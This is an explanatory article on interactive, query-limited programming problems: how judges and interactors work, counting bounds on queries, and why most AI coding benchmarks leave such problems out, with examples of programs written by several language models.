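# Interactive, query-limited problems in AI coding benchmarks and agent evaluations

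## What is an interactive problem, and how is it judged?

In competitive programming, contestants write programs to solve precisely stated problems, and a judging system runs each program to decide whether it works. The best-known venues include the website Codeforces, the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) for school students and the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC). In most contest problems, the program reads its whole input at the start and prints an answer. In an interactive problem, the program has to obtain the important part of the input by sending a limited number of queries to a second program, which the judges supply.

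Researchers use contest problems to measure how well language models write code because the judging is automatic and strict. Few problems in the resulting benchmarks are interactive. *InteractBench* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven earlier coding benchmarks and lists seven as having no interactive problems. Its own benchmark consists of 322 interactive problems.

### How judges test an ordinary program

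The ordinary kind of problem is called a batch problem. Verhoeff (2009), in *20 Years of IOI Competition Tasks*, defines it as a problem where all the input is available when the run begins and nothing the program does can change it.

Judges prepare secret test cases for such a problem in advance. In Kattis' *Problem Package Format* (2023), a specification for storing and sharing contest problems, each test case has an input file and an answer file. The system feeds the input file to the program's standard input, the stream of text that a program reads by default. A checker then receives the program's output and the answer file. The default checker splits both at spaces and line breaks and compares them piece by piece. The program must pass every test case within a memory limit, typically 2 GB, and a time limit, which judges derive from their own trial solutions. By default, the time limit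 is at least twice the running time of the slowest solution that should pass, and at most two thirds of the running time of the fastest one that should fail for slowness.

The IOI introduced automatic judging in 1994. Verhoeff recalls that before then, an evaluator operated each program by hand and once let one run overnight, hoping it would produce an answer.

A year later the IOI set its first interactive task, which Verhoeff had devised. The contestant's program had to flip switches and test wires to work out which switch each wire was connected to, with up to 90 wires and at most 900 commands.

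Here the judges cannot give the program under test, called the solver, an input file, because the file would reveal the wiring. They instead write an interactor, a program that holds the hidden data, answers the solver's queries and decides the verdict. In the Kattis format, each program reads what the other prints, and only the interactor can open the test files. The problem statement sets a protocol, which is the form and order of the messages, and usually a query budget, which is the largest number of queries the solver may use on one test case. A few tasks keep the budget secret; the USACO Guide, a training site for olympiad contestants, gives *Scales* from IOI 2015 as an example.

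### Finding the third zero

Luogu's *CF1520F1 Guess the K-th Zero (Easy version)* is a copy of a Codeforces problem in which the judges hide an array of zeros and ones and ask for the position of the k-th zero from the left. Li and colleagues illustrate the two kinds of problem with a small case of it that has 8 cells and k = 3. If the cells hold 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 0, the third zero is in cell 7.

As a batch problem, this is a beginner's exercise. The solver reads 8, 3 and then all eight cells, counts the zeros in order, and prints 7, the position of the third zero. The checker finds a 7 in the answer file and accepts.

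In the interactive version, the interactor first sends 8 (the length of the array) and 1 (the number of rounds, which is always one in the easy version), then 3 (the value of k). It doesn't send the values of the cells. To get the sum of cells l to r, the solver prints a line of the form "? l r". Every cell holds a zero or a one, so the number of zeros in an interval is its length minus its sum. The USACO Guide's solution is a binary search. It counts the zeros up to a midpoint, finds which side contains the k-th zero, and repeats the process on that side.

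| Solver's query | Interactor's reply | Zeros in the interval | Cells where the third zero can be |
|---|---|---|---|
| ? 1 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 to 8 |
| ? 1 6 | 4 | 2 | 7 or 8 |
| ? 1 7 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

The solver then prints "! 7" and exits. That line is the answer and does not count as a query. The interactor checks 7 against its array and accepts the answer.

Three queries were enough in this example. The problem allows 20, even when the array has 200,000 cells. Binary search needs at most 18 queries for an array of that size, whereas asking about one cell at a time could take close to 200,000.

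### The definition in symbols

Li and colleagues write the solver as S, the interactor as J, the hidden test case as x, the protocol as Π and the query budget as B. The transcript τ is the record of everything the two programs have exchanged. For an exchange of T rounds, with t running from 1 to T:

```
qₜ = S_qry(τₜ₋₁)          the solver's query
rₜ = J(x, τₜ₋₁, qₜ)       the interactor's reply
τₜ = τₜ₋₁ ∘ (qₜ, rₜ)      the transcript grows by one pair
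a  = S_out(τ)             the final answer, where τ = τ_T
```

S_qry is the part of the solver that produces queries, and S_out is the part that produces the answer. The starting transcript τ₀ holds what the interactor reveals at the start, which in the example is 8, 1 and 3. The hidden x appears in the interactor's line but not in the solver's. A batch solver would compute the answer, a, directly from x.

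The verdict is Accepted if and only if the transcript conforms to Π, the count Q_Π(τ) is at most B, and a is correct for x. The protocol defines what is counted, which is queries in the example and rounds or function calls in other problems. A solver that names cell 7 after 21 queries fails because it has exceeded B. A solver that names cell 7 after sending "? 5 3" also fails, because the protocol requires the left end of an interval to come first.

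### Interactors that change the hidden data

The interactor's line also contains the earlier transcript. This makes no difference for the k-th zero, because the judges fix the array before the exchange begins. Such an interactor is non-adaptive. An adaptive interactor may choose its hidden data during the exchange, as long as all its earlier replies remain true.

Suppose a solver stops after two queries, when the third zero must be in cell 7 or cell 8, and guesses 7. The guess is correct for the fixed array above. But an adaptive interactor could settle on an array with a one in cell 7 and a zero in cell 8, which also fits both replies, and reject the guess. A solver therefore can't rely on lucky guesses when the interactor is adaptive. Verhoeff's fuse-box task already used an adaptive interactor, a judge program that chose each reply to reveal as little information as possible.

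Li and colleagues describe a Codeforces problem in which the solver must submit all its queries at once, and the interactor may then choose both the hidden number and one query to leave unanswered. Their version of the interactor withholds the reply whose absence leaves the most candidates, and it accepts an answer only if a single candidate remains. In such cases, "correct for x" must be read slightly loosely, because no particular x exists until the solver has submitted its queries.

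### Flushing, and what the verdicts mean

Most programming languages collect printed output in a buffer, an area of memory, and send it in bulk because that is faster. This is harmless in a batch problem, where all the output is sent by the time the program ends. In an interactive problem, however, a query may still be in the buffer when the solver starts waiting for a reply. The interactor is still waiting for that query, so neither can proceed.

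The remedy is to flush the output, which makes the program empty its buffer immediately. ICPC's *Addendum to Judging Notes* (2024), a one-page guide for contestants at the World Finals, gives the command for each language, such as sys.stdout.flush() in Python. Contestants and models both forget to do this. In one run that Li and colleagues report, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had written a C++ solver for a problem with several test cases. The solver made two queries, printed its answer without flushing and tried to read the next case, which the interactor would send only after receiving the answer. The solver had also turned off a C++ default that flushes pending output before each read, a common way to gain speed. The logged processor time was zero milliseconds. A program does no work while it waits for input, so a limit on processor time alone would never end the run. The harness, the software that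 runs both programs, therefore needs a limit on elapsed time as well.

Codeforces has its own verdict for this mistake, "Idleness limit exceeded". At the ICPC World Finals, it gets "Time Limit Exceeded", the same verdict as a program that computes too slowly. Time that the judge program spends does not count against the solver.

The other verdicts carry over from batch problems but are harder to interpret. In the k-th zero problem, a solver that exceeds its budget gets "wrong answer", just like one that names the wrong cell. A solver that sends a malformed query receives −1 and must exit at once. If it continues, the verdict may be arbitrary, according to the problem statement. Judges report the first error they find, so a solver that is both slow and wrong may get "Wrong Answer", as ICPC points out, whereas a batch version would have run out of time before printing anything. Because it is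 hard to tell from the verdict alone why a solver failed, Li and colleagues record protocol violations, budget overruns and idle runs under separate labels.

### Queries as function calls

The examples so far use standard input and output, but in IOI problems the contestant often writes a function instead, which the judges compile together with their own code, called the grader. In IOI's *Prize*, the grader calls the contestant's function find_best(n) once, and it must return the label of the one box among n that contains a diamond. The function can get information about the boxes only by calling ask(i), which returns the number of prizes to the left of box i that are more expensive than the one inside it, and the number to the right.

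Each call to `ask` is a query and each returned pair is a reply, so the definition above applies. Tasks of this form are grader-linked. The solver avoids some of the trouble with messages because a function call returns its result directly, with no query to flush.

### Other uses of the word

*Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025), a benchmark of 235 problems from the IOI and the ICPC World Finals, uses "interactive" for tasks in which the contestant implements a function with a prescribed signature (its name, arguments and return type) and the judging code calls it. This definition covers *Prize*, but it also covers a function that receives the entire array as an argument and returns the position of the third zero, which is a batch problem with a different interface. The benchmark excludes ICPC problems that are interactive in the stricter sense, because they did not fit the standard input and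 output format. InteractBench includes a grader-linked task only if it involves several queries and an explicit budget.

On *Humanity's Last Code Exam*, OpenAI's o4-mini solved 25.2% of the ICPC problems at the first attempt and 6.5% of the IOI problems. The paper suggests this may be because models train mostly on standard input and output and are unprepared for the "interactive nature" of IOI tasks. That may be true, but the result is weak evidence about query-limited problems, because the IOI problems may simply be harder and the score does not separate tasks with hidden data from tasks that only ask for a function.

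People also call coding agents interactive. On benchmarks such as SWE-bench, which uses real software issues, or InterCode, the model itself takes part in the exchange by editing code, running it, reading the errors and editing again. In InteractBench's main test, the model writes one program before the first query, so the program has to contain a plan for any replies it may get. An agent could also work on an interactive problem by submitting a solver, reading the verdict and submitting a better one, but each solver would still have to interact with the interactor without the model's help.

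## What does a query limit test that ordinary tests cannot?

When judges test a batch solver, they can check its output, running time and memory use, but not how much of the input it needed to look at. Suppose a solver has to put six coins in order of weight. If it can read the weights, even trying all 720 orders is fast enough to pass. The IOI 2015 task *Scales* asks for the same order but hides the weights. The solver has to call functions that weigh the coins, and its score depends on how many weighings it makes.

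The USACO Guide gives the example of a task with N = 5,000 and a limit of 70,000 queries, which suggests a method that needs about N log N queries. Comparing every pair of items would take about 12.5 million comparisons. A batch solver could do that in a fraction of a second and pass an ordinary time limit, but the query limit rules out comparing every pair, however fast the code is.

### The counting bound

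A short counting argument shows how few queries could possibly be enough. Suppose each query has at most r possible replies and the solver may send at most q queries. A solver that makes no random choices always starts with the same query. Its second query depends only on the first reply, its third on the first two, and so on. The sequence of replies therefore determines the final answer, and there are at most r^q such sequences. If the hidden data can call for any of N different answers, a solver that is always right needs

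```
r^q ≥ N,   or equivalently   q ≥ log N / log r
```

The argument also covers a solver that makes random choices, because it applies to every possible outcome of those choices. It assumes that the solver gets information about the hidden data only from the replies.

In a simple example from MikeMirzayanov's guide for Codeforces users, the interactor hides a whole number from 1 to 1,000,000. The solver sends a number and learns whether the hidden one is smaller ("<") or not (">="). With two possible replies, 19 queries can separate at most 2^19 = 524,288 cases, so any solver that stops there is wrong for at least 475,712 of the million numbers. It may still guess correctly on a particular test, which is one reason for adaptive interactors. Twenty queries can separate 1,048,576 cases, and binary search needs no more than 20. The guide's problem allows 25.

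Binary search gets so close to the bound because each query splits the remaining candidates in half. Serapio, Panti and Wu (2026), in *On the Recurrent Themes of Constructives and Interactives in Informatics Olympiads*, call such queries "balanced queries". One of their examples, from an Indonesian olympiad, has three replies. The solver submits a set of numbers and gets YES if the hidden number is in the set, MAYBE if it is only next to a number in the set, and NO otherwise. The solver should choose the set so that about a third of the candidates fall under each reply. The number of queries then grows with the base-3 logarithm of n.

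The bound is a minimum, and the permitted queries may be too weak to reach it. If the solver could only ask about one number at a time, such as "Is it 7?", there would still be two possible replies, so the bound would still be 20. But each "no" would rule out only one candidate, so the worst case would take 999,999 queries.

*Scales* has 720 possible orders, close to the most that six weighings can separate. Each weighing has three possible results, so five weighings can separate at most 243 orders and six at most 729. DMOJ's *Editorial for IOI '15 P2*, a solution published by an online judge, confirms that six weighings are enough. A six-weighing solution has hardly any slack, because the first weighing must leave no more than 243 orders whatever its result, and even an equal split leaves 240.

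Sometimes the query limit rules out even binary search. In another task that Serapio and colleagues discuss, the solver must find a customer's shoe size by sending one shoe a day, and each reply comes a day late. Ordinary binary search earned only 16 of the 100 points, because a solver that waits for every reply takes two days to halve the range. The full solution sends the next shoe before the reply about the previous one arrives, and picks the sizes so that the remaining range shrinks along the Fibonacci numbers (1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on), by a factor of about 1.6 a day.

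### Three stolen books

Codeforces problem 2036G, *Library of Magic*, is a harder case. A library has two copies of each book numbered 1 to n, with n up to 10^18. A thief has taken one copy each of three different books, and the solver must find their numbers. The query "xor l r" returns the XOR of the numbers on all the remaining books from l to r. The solver can make at most 150 queries per test case.

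XOR compares two numbers in binary and gives a 1 wherever their digits differ. For example, 5 XOR 3 is 101 XOR 011, which is 110, or 6. A number XORed with itself gives 0, so the two copies in any complete pair cancel out. The reply is therefore the XOR of only the stolen numbers between l and r.

Suppose n is 10 and the thief took books 2, 5 and 9. Queries that start at 1 then get these replies:

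| Query | Reply |
|---|---|
| xor 1 1 | 0 |
| xor 1 x, for x from 2 to 4 | 2 |
| xor 1 x, for x from 5 to 8 | 2 XOR 5 = 7 |
| xor 1 x, for x = 9 or 10 | 2 XOR 5 XOR 9 = 14 |

Li and colleagues print a program by GPT-5.2 that solves the problem. It first sends "xor 1 10" and gets the total, 14. The reply to "xor 1 r" is zero when r is below 2 and non-zero from 2 on, so a binary search for the first non-zero reply finds the smallest stolen number, 2. The reply is 14 only from r = 9 on, so a second binary search, for the first reply equal to the total, finds the largest, 9. The program then sends "xor 1 8", which returns 7, and computes the middle number as 7 XOR 2 = 5.

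This works whenever the total is not zero. Call the stolen numbers s₁ < s₂ < s₃. From s₁ on, the replies are, in order, s₁, s₁ XOR s₂, and the total. None of these is zero, because there is no book 0, s₁ and s₂ differ, and the total is non-zero by assumption. The total also cannot appear before s₃. If s₁ equalled the total, s₂ XOR s₃ would be zero, so s₂ and s₃ would be the same book. If s₁ XOR s₂ equalled the total, s₃ would be zero, which is not a book number.

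Each binary search takes at most 60 queries because 10^18 lies between 2^59 and 2^60. The program also uses one query for the total and one for the middle number, so it needs at most 1 + 60 + 60 + 1 = 122 queries.

A third binary search, for the middle number, would bring the count to about 180 queries, over the limit of 150. Rearranging the searches would not help a solver that only checks whether each reply is zero. There are about 1.7 × 10^53 possible sets of three books, which is more than 2^176, so by the counting bound such a solver needs at least 177 queries. To stay within the limit, a solver has to use the actual numbers in the replies, as GPT-5.2's program does when it computes the middle number.

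The counting bound is weak here for solvers that use the numbers. A reply can be any of about 2^60 numbers, so the bound proves only that at least three queries are necessary. The true minimum is between 3 and 122.

### When the total is zero

The first binary search can fail if the three stolen numbers XOR to zero, as 3, 5 and 6 do. For those numbers, the reply to "xor 1 x" is zero both when x is below 3 and when x is 6 or more, so a zero doesn't show whether to search higher or lower.

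GPT-5.2's program has a separate branch for this case. It divides the numbers into blocks with the same number of binary digits: 1 alone, then 2 to 3, 4 to 7, 8 to 15 and so on. It queries the blocks in order until it gets a nonzero reply.

That reply must be the smallest stolen number. The total is zero only if each binary digit position holds a 1 in either none or two of the three numbers. The highest position containing a 1 therefore has a 1 in exactly two of them. These are the two larger numbers, so they share a block, and the smallest is alone in an earlier one. With 3, 5 and 6, the block "1" returns 0 and the block "2 to 3" returns 3.

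The program can now remove this number from later replies by XORing it out. When the other two numbers are both in range, the result is their XOR, which can't be zero because they differ. A single binary search finds the smaller of them. The larger is the XOR of the two numbers already found. This branch takes one query for the total, at most 59 for the blocks and at most 60 for the search, so at most 120 altogether.

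### A program that probes single numbers

GPT-4.1's program for the same problem also begins by querying the total. It then checks individual books with queries such as "xor 7 7", which returns 7 if a copy of book 7 is missing and 0 otherwise. It checks the first 50 numbers and the last 50, then uses its remaining queries on numbers spaced n/100 apart. If it hasn't found three stolen books by then, it outputs 1, 2 and 3.

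This always works for n up to 100, because the first and last 50 numbers cover the whole range. It almost never works when n is near 10^18 and the stolen books could be anywhere. In one of Li and colleagues' test cases, the stolen books are 1, 2^58 and 2^58 + 1. The program finds book 1, uses up its 150 queries without finding the others, and gets "wrong answer".

The program could have done much better. Its first two queries gave it the total, zero, and showed that book 1 was missing. One binary search of at most 60 steps would then have found the other two. But the program stores the total in a variable and never uses it again.

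GPT-4.1 had written a query check into this program, which stopped itself at 150 queries, so the budget did not have to cut it off. The budget still decided the outcome, because checking 150 single numbers covers a negligible part of the range. A time limit would also have stopped a program from checking all 10^18 numbers one at a time, so the outcome is partly due to the size of n.

### A correct method that asks too much

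A 2025 problem from AMPPZ, a Polish collegiate contest, isolates the effect of the query limit. A video game has up to 20 levels at which the player must choose between a left and a right pipe. Each level has up to 20 versions, and every pipe contains some number of coins and leads to a version of the next level. For each test run, the solver picks a starting version and a full sequence of left and right turns, and the interactor returns the total number of coins collected. After at most 300,000 test runs, the solver must predict the totals for up to 10,000 runs that the interactor chooses.

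DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a program that plays every possible run and stores the results in a table. Li and colleagues' harness counted 1,048,576 queries, or 2^20, which is the number of ways to make 20 left-or-right choices from one starting version. With 20 starting versions, the program would make about 21 million queries.

Without the query limit, and with enough time and memory, the table would answer every question correctly. Under the limit it fails, because it treats each run as a separate fact even though many runs share pipes. The game has at most 20 × 20 × 2 = 800 pipes, so the limit of 300,000 is generous, but it still forces the solver to use what the runs have in common.

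### What a budget leaves open

A query budget doesn't limit computation between queries. wxh010910, in *Submission #102632*, solved *Scales* for full marks with a program that searches for a complete weighing plan by brute force. It tracks which of the 720 orders are still possible and uses the counting bound to prune the search, abandoning a plan as soon as more orders remain than the weighings left could separate (more than 243 with five left, more than 81 with four, and so on). The program ran in 334 milliseconds. A budget of six weighings requires an economical plan, but the program's author can find it by search instead of insight.

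A query limit does not restrict computation, so judges also need a time limit. In a problem from the 2025 ICPC regional contest in Bangkok, GPT-OSS-120B's program generated random arrangements until it found a set with a rare property, and it had no other stopping condition. It used almost 20 seconds of processor time and sent none of its 400 permitted queries. Serapio and colleagues define query complexity and time complexity separately for this reason. In one of their tasks, which concerns the colours of N balls, the number of queries may grow only a little faster than N, while the running time may grow with N².

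A query limit can also leave the solver a choice between efficient methods. In the comments under m3tr0's post of solutions to the Codeforces round with the stolen books, a user describes a different approach from the one in GPT-5.2's program. When the total isn't zero, the user's approach finds the smallest stolen number, then the second smallest, and gets the largest from the total, while GPT-5.2's program searches for the smallest and the largest. When the total is zero, the user's code queries from 1 to 1, 1 to 3, 1 to 7 and so on, while GPT-5.2's program queries separate blocks. Both approaches fit within 150 queries, and an "accepted" verdict doesn't distinguish them.

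A tighter query limit rules out more strategies. With 25 queries to find a number up to a million, the solver doesn't have to split the range evenly and can still finish if each query leaves roughly 57% of the candidates in play. If each query leaves two thirds, the solver needs about 35 queries and fails. A limit of a million queries would allow it to try every number in turn.

The Codeforces problem described earlier is at the other extreme. The solver submits all its queries at once, and the interactor leaves one unanswered. Each answered query has three possible replies, so q queries can distinguish at most 3^(q−1) numbers. The problem requires exactly the smallest q that satisfies 3^(q−1) ≥ n. For n = 200,000, the solver must send 13 queries, and it fails if it sends 14, even if it names the right number.

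A query limit is enforced only on the cases that the judges test. In the Codeforces post *Counterexample to IOI Sphinx model code*, gelastropod (2026) reports that the IOI's own solution to a 2024 task can exceed the task's limit of 2,750 queries. The task is about a graph, a set of points joined by lines, whose points have hidden colours. gelastropod calculates that the published method may need up to 3,000 queries for 250 points. To check this, gelastropod gave all 250 points different colours, joined each of the first 248 to both of the last two, and ran the model code, which used 2,977 queries. This is one user's report, but even if it is wrong, passing every test shows only that a solver kept to the limit on those tests. Showing that it always will requires a proof about its worst case.

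## Why do most contest-based benchmarks leave interactive problems out?

A benchmark can enforce a query limit only if it has an interactor for the problem, and most benchmarks built from contest problems have no interactors. Of nine such benchmarks published from 2021 to 2026, four deliberately exclude interactive problems. Two of those four papers give reasons that concern interaction itself. One says that solutions to these problems cannot be judged using stored inputs and outputs, and the other says that the problems do not fit a uniform, automatic procedure. The other papers mostly leave the matter open.

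### What each benchmark did

In *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) gathered 10,000 problems from sites such as Codeforces and Kattis. They left out duplicates, problems that needed images, and problems without reference solutions and test cases, but they do not mention interactive problems. Each site has its own judging system, so they built one testing framework that merges the functions of several and compares a program's results with stored test cases.

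*Can Language Models Solve Olympiad Programming?* (Shi, Tang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark of 307 problems from the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO), selected from 484 because they came with a full written analysis. The paper doesn't mention interactive problems either, and a program passes if it produces the expected output on every hidden test. One of the problems, *The Lost Cow*, has a story about hidden information but is a batch problem. A farmer who doesn't know where a cow is walks back and forth along a line, going further each time. The program reads both positions at the start, and the problem prescribes the search pattern, so the program only has to compute how far the farmer walks. If the farmer starts at 3 and the cow is at 6, the farmer walks to 4, back to 1 and then to 6, for a total distance of 1 + 3 + 5 = 9.

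Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) removed interactive problems from the CodeContests dataset when they revised it in *CodeContests+*, so the original must have contained some. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) had released it with their code-writing system AlphaCode, in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*. The filter for interactive problems was one of eight, which together cut the dataset by 14%, from 13,610 problems to 11,690. The other seven removed problems with no statement, no correct submission, file input or output, essential images or crawling errors, as well as April Fools' Day problems and other low-quality ones. *CodeContests+* doesn't count interactive problems separately, so their share could be far smaller than 14%. It also gives no reason specific to them, and says only that the removed problems were incorrect or unsuitable for training.

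In their InteractBench comparison, Li and colleagues list CodeContests among the benchmarks with no interactive problems. CodeContests could still contain statements of interactive problems if the comparison counts only problems that a benchmark can judge, because a dataset can include a problem's statement without its interactor.

*CodeContests-O* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a later revision of the same dataset, has the most explicit policy. It excludes interactive problems because they need "real-time communication with an external grader". It also excludes tasks that ask only for a function, which would rule out grader-linked tasks. Both exclusions are meant to ensure "a uniform and automated environment".

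*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2025) filters out interactive problems by searching problem statements for keywords. It treats these problems as unsuitable for grading by input-output examples, and removes problems with several correct answers for the same reason.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) began *ICPC-Eval* with 139 problems from 11 contests. They first removed eight that were interactive, relied on images or lacked a standard solution, with the stated aim of keeping problems that a model could solve and the benchmark could verify well. They do not report how many of the eight were interactive. They then removed 13 more because they could not write a suitable special judge, a judging program made for one problem.

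*OJBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) went further and excluded every problem that needed a special judge. Its description of the selection process does not mention interactive problems, but the rule would exclude them because an interactor is also a judging program written for a single problem.

*AetherCode* is the hardest case to classify because Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) do not say whether any of its 456 problems are interactive. They exclude problems that depend on images and label those that need a special judge. The benchmark may include interactive problems, since its topic tags include "Interactive Problems" and its source contests include IOI 2024, which set the hidden-colours task whose model solution gelastropod tested.

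| Benchmark | Year | Problems | Interactive problems | Stated reason for leaving them out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 2021 | 10,000 | Not mentioned | None |
| CodeContests | 2022 | 13,610 | Some, number unknown | Does not apply |
| USACO | 2024 | 307 | Not mentioned | None |
| LiveCodeBench | 2025 | 612 | Filtered out | Unsuitable for input-output grading |
| ICPC-Eval | 2025 | 118 | Removed | General: problems must be solvable and verifiable |
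| OJBench | 2025 | 232 | Not mentioned in the selection rules | None, but special judges are often unavailable and hard to write |
| CodeContests+ | 2025 | 11,690 | Removed | General: incorrect or unsuitable for training |
| AetherCode | 2025 | 456 | Not stated | None |
| CodeContests-O | 2026 | 11,682 | Removed | Uniform and automatic judging |

### A stored file cannot answer queries

The k-th zero problem shows why input-output grading fails. The hidden array was 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 0, and the interactor answered three queries with 3, 4 and 4. Suppose a benchmark saved those replies in an input file. A solver that first queries the sum of cells 1 to 4 reads 3, which is correct. A solver that first queries cells 5 to 8 should get 1 but also reads 3. It then counts one zero in the right half instead of three and fails, even though its method is sound.

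Storing the sum of every interval in advance would not remove the need for an interactor, because a program would still have to read each query and return the matching sum. The list would also grow quickly, from 36 sums for an array of 8 cells to about 20 billion for one of 200,000.

The output is also a problem because a solver prints its queries as well as its answer, and two correct solvers can print different queries. A checker that compares everything they print with one answer file must reject at least one of them.

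The usual way of making new tests doesn't work on its own for interactive problems. For both CodeContests+ and CodeContests-O, a language model writes a program that generates inputs, and a known correct solution then runs on each input to produce the expected output. In an interactive problem, the correct solution can't produce anything useful until it gets replies to its queries, so someone first has to supply an interactor, the program that sends those replies.

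### Interactors are hard to get and hard to write

Contest organisers have an interactor for each of their interactive problems, but benchmark builders can seldom obtain it. CodeContests+, by Wang and colleagues, reports that Codeforces, LeetCode and AtCoder do not release their test cases. OJBench, by Wang and colleagues, describes special judges as "often unavailable and difficult to write". Neither paper counts how many interactors are public, so this evidence is indirect. The IOI is an exception because it publishes tests and judging programs, which Li and colleagues adapted for InteractBench.

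Without the original interactor, a benchmark team has to write a replacement for each problem. One comparison program can serve thousands of batch problems that have a single correct output. A problem with several correct outputs needs its own checker, but the checker can run after the solver has finished. An interactor has to answer queries while the solver is running, so its author must prepare for every query a solver might send, including malformed ones.

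Writing checkers alone was too much work for some teams. In ICPC-Eval, 25 problems needed a special judge. Xu and colleagues wrote judges for 12 and dropped the other 13 because they could not make correct and efficient ones. This removed more problems than the filter for images, interaction and missing solutions.

Language models have since made this work easier. Cai and colleagues have a model write a checker alongside the test generator, so they can keep problems with several correct answers, but they still exclude interactive ones. InteractBench shows that models can also write many interactors, though 31 of its 322 tasks needed human experts after three rounds of automatic attempts. The effort is now small enough to be practical for a specialised benchmark, but a team with 11,000 problems of mixed quality may reasonably decide that a small group of them doesn't justify a second kind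 of judging system.

### Contest sites restrict automated submission

A benchmark could avoid writing interactors by submitting each solver to the site that set the problem, as CodeElo does with Codeforces. But *AetherCode* points out that Codeforces forbids crawlers on its judging interface and limits how often users can submit. The benchmark would also depend on a service its builders do not control.

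The number of programs in a large evaluation makes this a serious obstacle. Jain and colleagues tested 52 models and generated 10 programs per problem. If every model attempted all 612 problems, there would be 318,240 programs. At an illustrative rate of one submission a minute, judging them would take 221 days.

Li, Choi and colleagues tested AlphaCode in simulated versions of ten Codeforces contests. They regard a live contest as an unbiased evaluation, but found that it adds much complexity and is "not a stable benchmark". They built CodeContests partly so that they could measure progress repeatedly without a live contest.

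### The case for excluding them

A comparison between models is fair only if every program is run on the same tests under the same rules. Stored test cases make this easy. Other researchers can run them on their own machines without asking a contest site for permission, and reuse them when a new model appears. Stored tests also make large-scale checking practical. Cai and colleagues checked their tests against about 11 million human solutions, with an average of 40 tests per problem. Running every solution on all the tests for its problem would take more than 400 million runs.

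A badly judged problem can also harm a benchmark more than a missing one. Jain and colleagues criticise older datasets for storing only one output for problems that have several correct ones, which penalises correct solutions. They cite the AlphaCode paper's estimate that about a quarter of CodeContests problems accept several outputs. An interactive problem without a working interactor would be worse, because almost every correct solution would fail.

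Even ordinary tests are hard to get right. Wang and colleagues note that a problem at the 2007 ICPC World Finals had an incorrect test case. On average, the final tests in CodeContests-O accept 89.4% of solutions known to be correct and reject 90.9% of those known to be wrong, so they misjudge roughly one in ten of each. A hastily written interactor would add another source of mistakes.

These are good reasons for a team without reliable interactors to leave interactive problems out, but weaker reasons for not telling readers about the omission. LiveCodeBench and CodeContests-O state their policy, so a reader can take their scores as measures of batch problem solving. The APPS and USACO papers do not address whether interactive problems are included, so a reader could easily take a score on either benchmark as a measure of contest programming in general.

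### How little an interactive failure changes the score

Some benchmarks do keep interactive problems, but only a few. Li and colleagues give counts for three of these benchmarks: CodeElo and LiveCodeBench Pro, which use Codeforces problems, and LiveOIBench, which uses informatics olympiad problems.

| Benchmark | Interactive problems | All problems | Most that failing them all can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
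| CodeElo | 17 | 408 | 4.2 percentage points |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 21 | 584 | 3.6 percentage points |
| LiveOIBench | 23 | 403 | 5.7 percentage points |

If w is the interactive share of the problems, b the fraction of batch problems that a model solves and i the fraction of interactive problems that it solves, then

```
overall score = (1 − w) × b + w × i
```

If a model solves no interactive problems (i = 0), its score is lower by w, the figure in the last column, than that of a model that solves the same batch problems and all the interactive ones. The gap is usually smaller. Suppose two models each solve 70% of the batch problems in LiveOIBench, and one also solves 70% of the interactive problems while the other solves none. They score 70% and 66%. A reader who saw only the 66% could not tell whether the second model fails whenever it has to ask for information or is slightly weaker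 at everything.

Differences of this size are also hard to distinguish from chance. For a model that solves about half of 408 problems, the 95% margin of error is about 4.9 percentage points either way, if the problems are treated as a random sample of similar ones. That is more than a model could lose by failing every interactive problem in CodeElo.

The counts may change as benchmarks add problems. *AetherCode* lists 387 problems for CodeElo instead of 408, which would raise the interactive share only to 4.4% if 17 were still interactive. The loss of 4.2 points also applies only if a score is the percentage of problems solved. CodeElo's main result is a rating comparable with those of human contestants, and the loss does not convert directly into a change in that rating.

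Reporting the interactive problems separately would help only a little. With 17 problems, each one is worth almost 6 percentage points, and a model that solves about half of them has a margin of error of roughly 24 points either way. With InteractBench's 322 problems, the margin is about 5.5 points. A model could score 100% on a benchmark with no interactive problems even if it couldn't solve any problems of that kind.

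### Do training sets have the same gap?

Several of these datasets are used for training as well as testing. Half of the 10,000 problems in APPS are for training, and Li, Choi and colleagues used CodeContests to fine-tune AlphaCode, that is, to continue its training on a narrower set of examples.

CodeContests+ and CodeContests-O are used for another kind of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model writes programs and is rewarded when they pass the tests. Without an interactor, the system can't test solutions to interactive problems, so it can't reward them correctly either. Both datasets exclude these problems by policy. Wang and colleagues used CodeContests+ to train a model with 32 billion parameters, and Cai and colleagues used CodeContests-O to train Qwen2.5-7B. To the extent that the filters worked, neither model got practice with interactive problems from these datasets.

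LiveCodeBench, the usual test of such training, also filters out interactive problems. Cai and colleagues' model improved from 25.05% to 34.57% on it, but that result doesn't show whether the model got better or worse at interactive problems.

This evidence covers two public datasets. The original CodeContests contained some interactive problems, and the APPS paper does not specify whether its training half has any. Models may also be trained on interactive problems at other stages. For example, Qwen2.5-7B had already been trained on a separate collection of Codeforces solutions before Cai and colleagues began reinforcement learning. None of these papers describes the private training data behind the leading commercial models. Leaving interactive problems out of training could plausibly lower scores on them, but none of these papers tests this by comparing models trained with and without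 such problems.

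## How can a benchmark judge interactive problems?

A benchmark can get its interactors in three ways. *CODEELO* (Quan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) submits each solver to the contest site and reads the verdict. *LiveOIBench* (Zou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) runs the judging programs that contest organisers publish. Li and colleagues wrote new interactors for most of InteractBench.

| Route | Whose interactor decides | Main cost | Main weakness |
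|---|---|---|---|
| Submit to the contest site | The organisers' | Permission and capacity on someone else's server | Other teams cannot freely repeat the test |
| Run published judge packages | The organisers' | Collecting and adapting the packages | Few contests publish them |
| Write a new interactor | The benchmark team's | Drafting it and checking it against known verdicts | It may disagree with the official one |

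### Sending solvers to the contest site

Quan and colleagues wrote a bot that submits each model's program to Codeforces and reads the result. A problem counts as solved only if the program passes every test. The team needs neither the hidden test data nor the interactor, so interactive problems, such as the paper's example of the three stolen books, take no extra work. Codeforces also runs the programs on the same machines it uses for human contestants, so the time limit is equally strict for both.

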